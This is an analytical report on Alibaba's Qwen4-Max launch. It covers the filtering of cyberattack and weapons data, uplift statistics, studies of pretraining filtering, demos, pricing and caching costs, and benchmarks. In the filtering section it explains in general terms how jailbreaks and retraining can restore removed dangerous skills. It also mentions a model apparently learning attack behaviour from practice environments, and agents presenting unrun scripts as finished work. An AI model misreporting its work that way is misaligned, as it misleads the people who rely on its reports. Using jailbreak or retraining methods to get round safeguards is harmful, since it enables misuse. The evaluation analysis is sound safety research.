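According to Stan, Alibaba said it had kept training data for defensive cyber tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data aimed at building attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Cohere's report probably didn't prompt the data filtering, although Stan presents these changes as following scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including that report. The changes became public after the report, but Qwen 4 was already in training by 22 September. If Alibaba filtered the data for the main training run, it must have started filtering at least a month before Cohere published anything. Removing attack data also wouldn't do much about the Beijing upload. If that behavior came from practice environments, Alibaba would have to clean up those environments, and it doesn't mention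 doing so in its statement.

*Alibaba lanza Qwen4-Max con 2,4 billones de parámetros* (Maldonado, 2026) describes the filtering as a way to remove offensive capabilities. It may not have achieved that purpose, because a model can learn an offensive skill from data that nobody would label as offensive.

According to Radar Digital, Alibaba told Reuters that Qwen4-Max scored 14.7 percent on a test of secure code generation, compared with 8 percent for its predecessor. Alibaba also said that internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly expand users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Reuters did not independently verify either result.

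The secure-code score improved by a large relative margin but remains low, and the test provides little evidence about the filtering. It measures whether the model writes programs that are hard to attack. A model could improve at this and also get better at attacking other people's programs, since both require understanding what makes code unsafe.

The finding about dangerous tasks is closer to the point. Researchers call this kind of effect "uplift":

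uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

The answer depends on who takes part, what the comparison group may use and how large the trial is. A beginner with a search engine, a beginner with an older chatbot and a professional with specialist tools would each give a different figure. If 10 percent of people succeed at a task without the model and 20 percent succeed with it, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A study with 20 in each group would usually find "no evidence" of this real difference. Alibaba's finding may rest on a large trial, a small one or automated tests with no human participants, and how much confidence it deserves depends heavily on which.

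### Leaving data out and training refusals

Developers usually make a model safer after it has learned most of what it knows. Refusal training changes how the model responds to dangerous requests, but the knowledge mostly stays in the weights. A cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can sometimes draw out that knowledge, and so can further training by anyone who has the weights.

In data filtering, the developer searches the training text for material that teaches a dangerous skill and removes it before the model can learn from it. If this works, a jailbreak can draw out much less dangerous knowledge, and an attacker who has the weights must teach the model the missing material from scratch.

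Filters miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. When dangerous documents are rare, a filter can remove more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million documents teach attack skills, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and leaves 50 dangerous ones in place. Most of the harmless documents it removes would be ones that resemble attack material, such as a defender's analysis of a recent break-in.

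The two methods work well together, and Alibaba seems to have divided them by subject. For cyberattacks, it emphasizes the data left out of training. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Radar Digital mentions special datasets and adjustments in post-training, the later stage when models are normally trained to refuse requests.

Data filtering adds less protection to a closed model such as Qwen4-Max than to an open one, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model. It would still help against jailbreaks, and if somebody stole the weights. It would matter more for the smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba promised to open, if the company used the same filtered data for them.

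### Experiments on filtered data

The best-known experiment on filtering for open models concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on the full data, and others on data from which the team had removed text related to biological threats. The team used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents and then ran a trained classifier on those, so filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

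The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The team then tested the safeguard by training the filtered models on biothreat-related text. They withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. This is a big improvement over refusals, but a determined group could train them on more, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the original training text.

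The experiment also exposed a weakness in the filtering. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool might, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason about them.

Results at Anthropic were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. This reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on questions about these weapons by 33 percent while preserving their useful abilities.

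Data filtering is likely to work less well for cyberattacks than for biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specialized facts and procedures in a limited literature, which a filter can find by its vocabulary. Attacking software depends more on general skill at reading code, noticing what the programmer overlooked and trying things out, which a model learns from millions of ordinary programs and bug reports. No developer who wants to sell a programming assistant would remove this material.

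Feedback is also much faster in software. A model that lacks a fact about a pathogen can't run a laboratory experiment to find it, but an agent with a test machine can run a program, read the error and try again within seconds. Qwen4-Max is built for long tasks of this kind, and its million-token window can hold plenty of documentation that the filter kept out of training. The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found with search tools could therefore matter more here than in their experiment.

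Qwen4-Max's size adds further uncertainty, because a more capable model may work out more of the filtered-out material from the remaining data. It has about ten times as many active parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models and nearly 350 times as many total parameters.

Cyber filtering may still help by depriving the model of ready-made attack tools and the habits of experienced intruders, which would slow down an unskilled user more than an expert. But the biology results don't show how large that effect is.

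### Finding a flaw and using it

Alibaba's distinction between defensive and offensive data is hardest to maintain where it matters most, in the search for software flaws. A defender who suspects a flaw in a program typically does the following:

1. Read the code and find a place where unexpected input could cause trouble.
2. Work out which inputs would reach that place.
3. Build a test that triggers the fault, to confirm that it is real.
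4. Change the code and check that the test no longer succeeds.

An attacker also needs the first three steps, but then goes on to turn the fault into control over the machine, avoid detection and move on to other computers. Data about those later stages is a sensible target for a filter. Alibaba says it kept data about "finding" flaws, which would cover the first three steps if the word has its usual meaning.

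Even published fixes can help attackers, because they show which lines of a program were unsafe. Anyone who understands a fix can look for machines that don't have it yet. A model trained on many pairs of faulty and corrected code learns both to correct a flaw and to identify a flaw from its correction.

Filtering the later stages also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks. Companies hire security testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and analysts have to recognize an intruder's methods to write detection rules. Cohere's benchmark task was a small example, since it required knowledge of how malicious downloads work.

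If the filter worked, the model should therefore find and repair flaws about as well as an unfiltered one but be clearly worse at turning them into working attacks, a prediction outsiders could test.

### What outsiders would need to check the claim

Chinese developers have rarely published safety results of any kind. An October survey by SemiAnalysis, summarized by Radar Digital, covered 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. It found public safety evaluations for 31 releases (3.6 percent), and only nine of those had results published by the model's release day. The survey counted only publications, so it doesn't show how much testing the companies did internally.

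A useful disclosure for Qwen4-Max would cover the stage of training at which Alibaba applied the filter, the kinds of material and amount of text it removed, and its error rates on a hand-labelled sample. It would also have to cover the practice environments, because a model can learn to attack by trial and reward even if it has never read a description of an attack.

Showing that the filter worked takes a comparison. A second full-size model would cost too much, but Alibaba could train two small models that differ only in their data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Comparing Qwen4-Max with Qwen3.8-Max is cheaper and less conclusive, since the architecture and probably much of the other data changed too. One way to reduce that problem is to give both models a set of defensive tasks and a set of offensive ones and calculate

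(change in offensive score) − (change in defensive score).

A clearly negative result would fit Alibaba's account. If both scores rose by the same amount, the filter probably did little. The tests would have to be similarly difficult, because a model that already scores near the maximum on one has little room to improve.

When Qwen4-Max fails to produce an attack in a test through the API, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill, the model was trained to refuse, or Alibaba's servers blocked the request. To separate these causes, Alibaba could give trusted evaluators a version without refusal training or server-side blocking. If independent researchers had the weights, they could remove the refusals themselves, then train the model on attack material and measure how much training it takes to bring the skill back.

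Outsiders can more easily examine the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear training, since its effect should be visible in the model's answers. Evaluators can send dangerous requests in many wordings, along with harmless ones on the same subjects, and count how often the model refuses each kind. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refused every question on these subjects would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

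## The sales pitch: an AI teammate for long professional tasks

Alibaba called its launch post "Your New Teammate Has Arrived", the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reports in *阿里的 Qwen4-Max 能当我们的炒股搭子吗？* (2026). Stan sums up the pitch as an AI teammate for work, creativity and discovery. Alibaba's teammate takes on the job itself, whereas a chatbot mostly gives advice and leaves the job to the user. The teammate works in the specialist software staff use and produces a spreadsheet, a 3D scene or a program for a machine tool.

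Alibaba supported this with examples. DoNews's *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (2026) lists 3D modelling in Blender, game development, car manufacturing, investment research, legal due diligence and support for doctors in critical care. 凤凰网 adds two scientific projects. Some examples include figures, but others are little more than the name of a field. Neither article names anyone outside Alibaba who checked the results.

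A successful example proves that the model can do the task at least once. It doesn't show how often the model fails, because the company chooses what to publish. If a model succeeds with probability p and the company tries n times, the chance of getting at least one success to show is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A customer who has it try a job only once would see it fail 90 percent of the time.

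### Live Delivery

People who give an agent a long job often have to wait until the end to find out whether it understood them. Alibaba's answer is a workflow it calls Live Delivery. The model first gives the user a simple working version. The user comments on it, the model extends it, and they repeat this until the user is satisfied.

Alibaba's example is a website that explains physics to school classes. According to 凤凰网, the model delivered 14 usable versions, and the last had 3D animations, interactive experiments and detailed explanations.

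For example, suppose a job takes ten hours and there is a 30 percent chance that the model has misunderstood it. A user who finds out at the end loses three hours on average. If the first version arrives after one hour, the average loss is 18 minutes. In return, the user has to keep checking drafts, which is a drawback for someone who wanted to hand the job over completely.

It also becomes harder to tell how much of the result is the model's own work. If a teacher commented on each version of the physics site, the model had 13 rounds of advice before it delivered the last one. 凤凰网 doesn't report what the comments were or how long the project took. The site is weak evidence that the model can work alone, though the process is probably closer to how most people would want to use the model.

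凤凰网 describes Live Delivery as a mechanism within the model, while Deutscher says the open-source Qwen-Live-Delivery-Plugin makes the model work this way. Both could be right if Alibaba trained the model to deliver in stages and the plugin supplies the instructions and tools to do so. Alibaba had released a similar add-on in August, Qwen-MM-Plugins, which gives existing agent software image and video processing and a memory of what the model has seen.

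### Car parts and Alibaba's own servers

In the best-known figure from the launch, Alibaba reports that Qwen4-Max reduced the human time needed to program a machine tool by 95 percent, from 475 minutes per part to 24. The program tells the computer-controlled tool where to move and how fast as it cuts a part out of metal. According to 凤凰网, the model also helped plan the production line, design parts and check the machining in the same project.

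The 24 minutes are people's time and exclude the model's running time. So somebody still works on every part, presumably to give instructions and review the program. 凤凰网 doesn't give the number of parts behind the figure or the share of programs that failed.

Failures would have to be very common to wipe out the saving in labour. If one program in ten were useless and a person had to start again from scratch, the average would rise to

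24 + 0.1 × 475 ≈ 72 minutes,

which is still 85 percent less than before. But this assumes that someone notices the bad programs. One that reaches the machine can ruin the part or break the tool, and a figure for minutes saved leaves that out.

Alibaba also had the model improve some of the company's own systems. In data labelling, it cut the cost of using models by 10 percent. In rescheduling offline jobs across processors, it found the best solution more than 14 times faster than the earlier method. A faster search reaches the same schedule sooner or leaves time to look for a slightly better one, but it doesn't reduce the number of processors Alibaba needs by the same factor. The speedup would be less impressive if the earlier method was badly tuned.

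### Investment research, tried again by journalists

In the finance example, the model analysed derivatives based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. It used 90 tools and collected data from several markets. The tools were connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. The model produced an Excel workbook and an editable PowerPoint presentation, with a source for every number.

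This example has the best outside evidence because 雷峰网 wrote a similar task and gave it to four Chinese models: Qwen4-Max, Tencent's Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four used the same agent software and financial tools, and the same market data, which the journalists froze after trading closed on 16 November. Each model ran at its default setting, and Qwen4-Max also ran at "xhigh", the more intensive reasoning setting Alibaba used for its published scores.

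The models had to explain why index futures were trading below the index. They also had to deliver a workbook that did all its calculations with formulas, and five to eight slides with charts a colleague could edit. All five attempts got the core numbers right and included everything the journalists asked for.

When the journalists opened the workbooks in Excel and recalculated them, only the one from Qwen4-Max's default setting had no errors. In the other four, some volatility cells showed "#NAME?", which Excel displays when it doesn't recognize something in a formula. The default version used an old function, STDEV, that worked. The xhigh version contained 9,247 formulas and no numbers typed in by hand, but it still had the error. 雷峰网 found a similar pattern in a second task, written for ordinary investors.

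This good result for Alibaba supports the claim that the model can do this kind of work. Its lead over the other models is less certain. The same model passed at one setting and failed at a supposedly better one, so luck may have played a part, and there were too few workbooks to tell. An analyst could also fix a wrong function name in minutes, while a wrong assumption about when a contract expires would be much harder to spot. All the models avoided mistakes in the core figures.

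Four of the tasks cost 30.5 yuan with Qwen4-Max, about nine times as much as with DeepSeek. Both amounts are tiny compared with an analyst's pay. The time the analyst spends checking the work, which the bill doesn't include, matters more to an employer.

### Games, 3D scenes, law and medicine

Alibaba showed game projects in the Unity and Unreal engines and 3D modelling in Blender. DoNews doesn't report how long these ran or describe the finished work, so independent tests are more informative.

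网易's *实测Qwen 4 Max* (2026), published the day after the preview opened, tested the preview at a very high reasoning setting in Qoder, Alibaba's programming tool. One task was to build a browser game in which the player steers a paper plane through glowing rings between floating islands. The model built a complete game with scoring and a 60-second countdown, and the reviewer put the result at about the level of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 had added features of its own, such as extra points for hitting the centre of a ring.

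Qwen4-Max did worse when the reviewer asked it to draw a quiet, sunlit afternoon using only code. The light from the window looked good, but the corners of the room had hard black lines, and the plants and floor looked like a stage set. The reviewer preferred the pictures by Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that Qwen4-Max was far from the frontier in this respect.

The comparison with Fable was somewhat unfair. The Fable picture came from a user who had posted it online, and people tend to post their best results. The picture had also taken three hours to render. Still, the article concluded that Qwen4-Max was better at code and 3D work than before, but had slightly weak taste and was far behind Fable 5.2.

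The reviewer also asked the model to build, light and render a Blender scene of a repair dock for giant spaceships in orbit around Jupiter, and told it not to present a script it had never run as finished work. Anyone who uses agents for long jobs has reason to add such a warning, and a company's selected examples are very unlikely to show this kind of failure.

Much less evidence is available for law and medicine. In legal due diligence, lawyers read a company's contracts, debts and disputes before a deal, and missing one clause can be expensive. One good example can't show how often the model misses something. Alibaba claims first place on a test of legal agents, but with a score of only 21.3. DoNews mentions the critical-care example briefly and doesn't say whether doctors assessed the model's advice or whether the cases involved real patients.

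### A coolant and a drug candidate

Alibaba's most ambitious claims are about science. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen4 worked without help for 48 hours, screened 2.7 million candidate molecules, completed four rounds of design, synthesis and testing, and found a new coolant that chemists could make.

Screening 2.7 million molecules in 48 hours means about 16 per second, so the model must have screened them with quick calculations and kept laboratory work for a handful. Four rounds in that time would leave 12 hours for each, including the chemistry. An automated laboratory might manage this, or the 48 hours may cover only the computation. 凤凰网 doesn't say who or what carried out the synthesis, and it gives no measurements to compare with existing coolants.

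Making a new material is often harder than finding a promising one by calculation. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven other models on finding heat-conducting materials for computer chips. On average, each model found between 1.3 and 4 new materials per run by calculation, but only one material from the whole test had a plausible route to synthesis. Solids for chips differ from liquid coolants and may well be harder to make. But if Qwen4 really took a coolant from calculation to a physical sample, that was the most valuable part of the project and the one that most needs a full description.

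In the second project, the model searched for a molecule that binds to an important target in Alzheimer's disease. It made 454 tool calls and ran 3,239 computational evaluations. Its best molecule had a "nominal" binding affinity about 3.6 times that of the starting molecule.

The word "nominal" matters, because this appears to be a calculated value. At room temperature, a 3.6-fold change in affinity corresponds to a change in binding energy of

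RT ln 3.6 ≈ 0.59 × 1.28 ≈ 0.76 kilocalories per mole,

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. Even careful methods of calculating binding energy are often wrong by about one kilocalorie per mole, which is more than the whole improvement. Picking the best of many candidates makes this worse, because the winner is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable. The molecule may be better than the starting point, but only a laboratory measurement could show it. A drug for Alzheimer's would also have to reach the brain and be safe.

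An OpenAI project from June shows what a fuller account looks like. GPT-5.4 improved a reaction that chemists use to make drugs, working with an automated laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. *GPT发AI原创新成果了* (听雨, 2026) reports that people wrote the prompts for generating and scoring ideas, chose four of the model's top-ranked plans to test, and reproduced the result by hand. OpenAI's partner still called the discovery nearly autonomous, but these details let readers judge whether that is fair.

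### The longer runs of August

Alibaba had made long, independent work the main selling point of Qwen3.8-Max in August. The Decoder describes five demonstrations.

| Task | Reported length | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Build oh-my-cli, a command-line tool | 16 days | 265 saved changes to the code by 30 July |
| Reproduce a research paper, then improve on it | About 125 hours | All six main results reproduced, and a gain of 2.7 points on a mathematics test |
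| Enter a 2025 data competition | 24 hours | Ahead of 458 of 526 human teams |
| Shrink a circuit used in encryption | About 500 rounds | 678 logic gates, down from 8,298 |
| Run online shops in a simulation | One simulated year | 416,252 yuan, from 100,000 |

In the 16-day project, the model turned user requests into a list of tasks, assigned them to itself, wrote the code and tested it. Alibaba says no human stepped in. The number of changes shows that the model kept working, but not whether the tool was good.

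The paper reproduction is more convincing. The model had the paper but no code, and it wrote 7,600 lines and ran 33 training jobs across the reproduction and the attempt to improve on it. The six results it reproduced were already published, so its versions could be checked against them. The improvement on the paper's method is weaker evidence. The model tried 18 ideas of its own and gained 2.7 points on AIME24, less than the value of one of the test's 30 competition problems. Even if none of the ideas had helped, the best of the 18 would be expected to score about 2.7 points higher by chance, assuming random variation in each score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

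The circuit is the easiest to verify, because a computer can count the gates and test whether the smaller design does the same job. The starting design was bloated, though, so the 92 percent reduction is larger than it would have been from a good engineer's version. The run lasted 500 rounds, which fewer than one run in 100 would have done if every round had carried a 1 percent risk of ruining the design for good. Either the model rarely made such mistakes, or it could recover from them, perhaps because the software kept earlier versions.

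The Qwen team credits this ability to work on long tasks to reinforcement learning (training by practice and reward). For Qwen3.8-Max, the team added jobs that last several days, folders of files instead of single documents, and different kinds of agent software to the training. The model's average score on an internal set of more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725. The score peaked at about 4,000 practice environments and fell slightly as more were added.

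Alibaba went further in September, when it reported that Qwen3.8-Max had spent over a month improving its own training, far longer than the 48-hour coolant search. In November the company put less weight on how long the model could work without people and more on what it could deliver to them. Live Delivery depends on the user coming back to comment, whereas in August Alibaba boasted that nobody needed to.

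## The price cut and the cost per task

Alibaba markets Qwen4-Max for long professional tasks. An agent working for hours on one can use millions of tokens, and the customer pays for all of them. Alibaba says the average task on Work360, its own benchmark, costs about 60 percent less with Qwen4-Max than with Qwen3.8-Max. The new model uses fewer tokens, but most of the saving comes from lower prices.

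### The new price list

The table gives prices per million tokens. The dollar prices for Qwen4-Max come from *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026), those for Qwen3.8-Max from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and the Beijing prices from Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*.

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, international | $2.00 | $1.50 | −25% |
| Output, international | $6.00 | $4.50 | −25% |
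| Cached input, international | $0.25 | $0.075 | −70% |
| Input, Beijing | 12 yuan | 10 yuan | −17% |
| Output, Beijing | 36 yuan | 30 yuan | −17% |

Output includes the model's reasoning, and a single response can run to 393,216 tokens, which would cost about $1.77. Both models have a flat rate up to a million tokens of input, whereas Alibaba triples the price of its smaller Qwen3.7-Plus for requests above 256,000 tokens.

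Cached input is text that Alibaba's servers have already processed in an earlier request. The new rate is as low as 0.5 yuan per million tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *千问Qwen4-Max API提速至100+ tokens/s，价格不变* (2026). The 70 percent cut applies to customers who let Alibaba's system find repeated text automatically. But Qwen3.8-Max also had a cheaper rate of $0.17 for developers who marked in advance what to store, according to LLM Reference. For them, the price of reading stored text fell by 56 percent.

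The preview was even cheaper for a few days. 钛媒体's *Qwen4-Max预览版已首发上线阿里Token Plan* reported a limited-time price for Token Plan subscribers as low as a tenth of the normal one, so anyone who budgeted from the preview would have underestimated their later costs.

### Why agents send the same text again

An agent works by sending the model a series of separate requests. The model keeps no memory between them, so the agent's software normally resends the whole history each time, including the instructions, the documents, and every earlier command and result. By the fiftieth request, the model has received the original instructions 50 times.

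Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. The first request contains 20,000 tokens and the fiftieth contains 118,000, so the total input is

50 × (20,000 + 118,000) / 2 = 3.45 million tokens.

Only 118,000 of those tokens are new when the agent sends them. The other 97 percent are repeats. If the cache catches every repeat, the job costs:

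| | Tokens | Qwen3.8-Max prices | Qwen4-Max prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | $0.24 | $0.18 |
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | $0.83 | $0.25 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.15 | $0.11 |
| Total | | $1.22 | $0.54 |

The bill falls by 56 percent for the same number of tokens. Someone who looked only at the advertised input and output prices would expect a 25 percent drop.

The cache won't catch every repeat. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* explains that the system compares requests from the beginning and can reuse text only up to the first difference. If it has stored "ABCD", a request beginning "ABE" can reuse "AB", but one beginning "BCD" can reuse nothing. An agent that shortens its history to save space, or puts the current time at the top of every request, can therefore lose most of the discount. Alibaba also doesn't guarantee that automatic caching will work, even for two identical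 requests. If a tenth of the repeated tokens in the example missed the cache, the bill at Qwen4-Max prices would rise from $0.54 to $1.01.

Developers can get more certainty by marking the text to store. TrustList's *Qwen4-Max launch* (2026) lists storage at $1.875 per million tokens for five minutes or $3 for an hour, compared with $1.50 for ordinary input. Each use of the five-minute cache restarts the clock, but an agent that waits six minutes for a test to finish pays to store the text again. The five-minute option pays for itself the first time the agent reuses the text. The one-hour option takes two reuses, because it adds $1.50 to the first request and each reuse saves $1.425.

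### What is known about Work360

The Qwen team developed Work360 to simulate professional work. DoNews reports that it covers 26 fields, divided into 182 subfields and 721 specialities. Qwen4-Max scored 52.69, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 47.74.

The number of specialities shows how broad the test is, but not how good. DoNews doesn't give the number of tasks or explain who grades them, what a point means, or whether half-finished tasks earn partial credit. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* calls Work360 an in-house benchmark, so outsiders probably can't rerun it. Alibaba chose the tasks and may have used similar ones in training.

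If the test had one pass-or-fail task for each of the 721 specialities, and the two models' results varied independently, the standard error of the 4.95-point gap between them would be about 2.6 points. The gap would then probably be real. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because both models presumably attempted the same tasks.

The scores also affect what the cost figures mean, since customers pay for failed attempts too. Alibaba reports an average cost per task of $4.43 with the old model and $1.67 with the new one. If the score is the percentage of tasks completed, the cost per completed task is

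$4.43 / 0.4774 ≈ $9.28 with Qwen3.8-Max and

$1.67 / 0.5269 ≈ $3.17 with Qwen4-Max.

On that reading, the saving is 66 percent, slightly better than the one Alibaba advertises.

### Why the saving is 62 percent in dollars and 58 percent in yuan

Reports of the launch differ on the size of the saving. The fall from $4.43 to $1.67 is 62 percent, but TechNode gives the same average as falling from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan, or 58 percent. DoNews has both versions in one article, with "over 60 percent" in the headline and 58 percent in the text.

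Both figures are right. They differ because Alibaba cut its dollar prices by more than its yuan prices. Qwen3.8-Max cost 12 yuan or $2.00 per million tokens of input, a ratio of 6.00 yuan to the dollar. Qwen4-Max costs 10 yuan or $1.50, a ratio of 6.67. The average task costs have almost exactly the same ratios:

26.58 / 4.43 = 6.00 and 11.16 / 1.67 = 6.68.

Alibaba therefore seems to have counted the tokens once and applied two price lists to that count. The match also suggests that cached input for Qwen3.8-Max cost about 1.5 yuan in Beijing, so the cut to 0.5 yuan would be about 67 percent.

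The larger price cut abroad mostly removed a surcharge on international customers. 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, converts $1.50 to about 10.1 yuan, or roughly 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, international customers paid about 12 percent more than Chinese ones for Qwen3.8-Max and pay almost the same for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba Cloud's price list, which uses a less favourable exchange rate for dollars, shows the same trend. The Singapore price was 56 percent above the Beijing price for Qwen3.7-Max, 25 percent for Qwen3.8-Max and 9 percent for Qwen4-Max.

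Customers outside China may not get the 62 percent saving. In Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong, Alibaba Cloud lists both models at the Beijing prices under its "Global" option. Input and output prices for those customers fell by only 17 percent, so their saving should be closer to 58 percent.

### How much comes from using fewer tokens

On Work360, Qwen4-Max used about 24 percent fewer tokens than its predecessor at the xhigh reasoning setting and 35 percent fewer at the less intensive High setting, according to DoNews. It is unclear which setting the cost figures refer to. 一水 mentions the 35 percent and the cost reduction together, so the cost figures may be for High.

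If the number of tokens falls by a fraction t and every price falls by a fraction p, the cost falls by

1 − (1 − t)(1 − p).

With p at 25 percent, the result is 43 percent for t = 24 percent and 51 percent for t = 35 percent. Both are below 62 percent, so something else must account for the rest, most likely the extra discount on cached input.

| Average cost per task | 24% fewer tokens | 35% fewer tokens |
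|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | $4.43 | $4.43 |
| After the cut in tokens | $3.37 | $2.88 |
| After a 25% cut in all prices | $2.53 | $2.16 |
| Reported for Qwen4-Max | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Left for cheaper caching to explain | $0.86 | $0.49 |

Cheaper caching can explain that much only if cached input made up a large part of the old bill. If c is its share, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

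(1 − t) × [0.75(1 − c) + 0.30c],

because cached input now costs 30 percent of its old price and everything else 75 percent. For the result to equal 1.67/4.43, c has to be 56 percent if tokens fell by 24 percent, or 38 percent if they fell by 35 percent. At $0.25 per million, that means between 6.7 and 10 million cached tokens per task with the old model. These are plausible numbers for long agent jobs. In the 50-step example above, cached input made up 68 percent of the old bill.

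The calculation assumes that new input, cached input and output all fell by the same percentage, that the cache caught the same share of repeated input for both models, and that Alibaba priced everything at list rates with automatic caching. DoNews adds that the token savings are "at the same performance", so Alibaba may have measured them on different runs from those it used to calculate the average costs.

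The weakest assumption is that input and output fell by the same percentage. If Alibaba counted only output tokens, input may have fallen by more, because a job with fewer steps also resends its history fewer times. Cutting the example from 50 steps to 38 removes 24 percent of the output but 37 percent of the input, and cutting it to 33 removes half of the input. Some of what the table attributes to caching could therefore come from shorter jobs. Counts of input, cached and output tokens for each model would settle this.

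If the assumptions hold, the price changes lower the cost per task more than the model's reduced token use does. At the new prices, Qwen3.8-Max would have cost between $2.20 and $2.57 for the average task, a saving of 42 to 50 percent. Switching to Qwen4-Max at the old prices would have saved 24 to 35 percent.

Some of the price cut may reflect the new architecture, which needs less computation per token. The dollar price and the number of active parameters both fell by 25 percent. That could be a coincidence, since the Beijing price fell by only 17 percent, and Alibaba could sell at a thin margin or a loss to win customers. Alibaba can also raise the price again. 凤凰网科技 calls 0.5 yuan the "current" preferential price for cached input and gives no end date. If the price of cached input returned to its old proportion of the normal input price, the average task would cost between $2.16 and $2.53.

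Savings also vary with the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents complete tasks by typing computer commands, DoNews reports that Qwen4-Max used 48 percent fewer tokens at xhigh and 49 percent fewer at High. Combined with the 25 percent price cut, this would lower costs by 61 or 62 percent before any extra discount on caching. A company that uses agents mainly for programming may therefore save more than Work360 suggests. A company that sends short, unrelated questions will benefit little from caching and may save little more than 25 percent.

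### Rivals and outside measurements

The best independent support comes from Artificial Analysis. 一水 reports that the firm's test suite cost about 67 percent less to run with Qwen4-Max than with Qwen3.8-Max, while the score on its overall index rose by nine points. This saving, measured on tests Alibaba did not choose, is slightly larger than Alibaba's own figure. If the firm paid list prices and used no caching, Qwen4-Max must have used about 56 percent fewer tokens. With caching, a smaller reduction would explain the saving.

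As a rough check on these amounts, 雷峰网's finance and investment tasks cost about 7.6 yuan each with Qwen4-Max, somewhat less than the Work360 average of 11.16 yuan. Qwen4-Max is much cheaper than its predecessor but not cheap by Chinese standards, since DeepSeek cost far less for the same work.

Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out three days before TrustList's launch date for Qwen4-Max, costs $7.50 per million tokens of output. Alibaba charges 40 percent less, but Qwen4-Max would lose that advantage if it wrote 67 percent more tokens for the same job. Output may also be a small part of the bill. In the 50-step example, it accounts for about a fifth of the cost at Qwen4-Max prices.

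What a customer wants to know is the cost of a finished job:

(new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) / success rate.

A price list contains three of these seven quantities. The rest depend on how much the model reasons, how many steps it takes, how well the agent's software uses the cache and how often the job succeeds. Different companies' models also split the same document into different numbers of tokens. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Flash-Next wrote far more tokens than Claude Sonnet 5 but cost less per task, so a low token count doesn't guarantee a low bill.

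Chinese companies have begun to advertise cost per task. 陈 (2026), in *写代码、做PPT，AI干活越来越省钱！多家科技大厂发布新模型，开始比拼任务成本*, described several large technology companies as competing on it. On the day Qwen4-Max went on sale, TechNode reported that Tencent's new Hy4 flash had cut task costs by 95 percent in internal tests. Cost per task is a better measure than price per token, but it is easier for a company to make it look favorable, because the company picks the tasks and the model to compare against. Tencent's 95 percent and Alibaba's 62 percent are relative to different starting points, so they don't show which model is cheaper.

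Cost per task also leaves out waiting time. On 30 November, Alibaba raised the API's output speed to more than 100 tokens per second at the same prices, according to 凤凰网科技. At 100 tokens per second, the example's 25,000 output tokens would take a little over four minutes, plus the time spent processing input and running tools.

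## Test results: Alibaba's table and outside rankings

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it published scores on 16 tests. The model came first on four, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 came first on the other 12, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Outside evaluators have since placed Qwen4-Max close to the best models at building web pages and well behind them on a broader set of tasks.

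### Alibaba's own scores

Stan, citing the website FourWeekMBA, gives two coding results from Alibaba's charts.

| Test | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

The 1.5-point lead on DeepSWE is so small that it is safer to call the result a tie. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved and the two models' results varied independently, a test would need more than 6,000 tasks to show that a gap of this size was probably real. Fewer tasks would be enough if both models tended to fail the same ones.

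Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests how well agents complete tasks by typing commands, with tasks from fields such as software, machine learning, science, hardware and security. An attempt earns credit only if it passes every automatic check. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times and averages the results. Alibaba's scores of 48.5, 59.6 and 67.2 percent are consistent with the same procedure, since they correspond to 96, 118 and 133 successes in 198 attempts.

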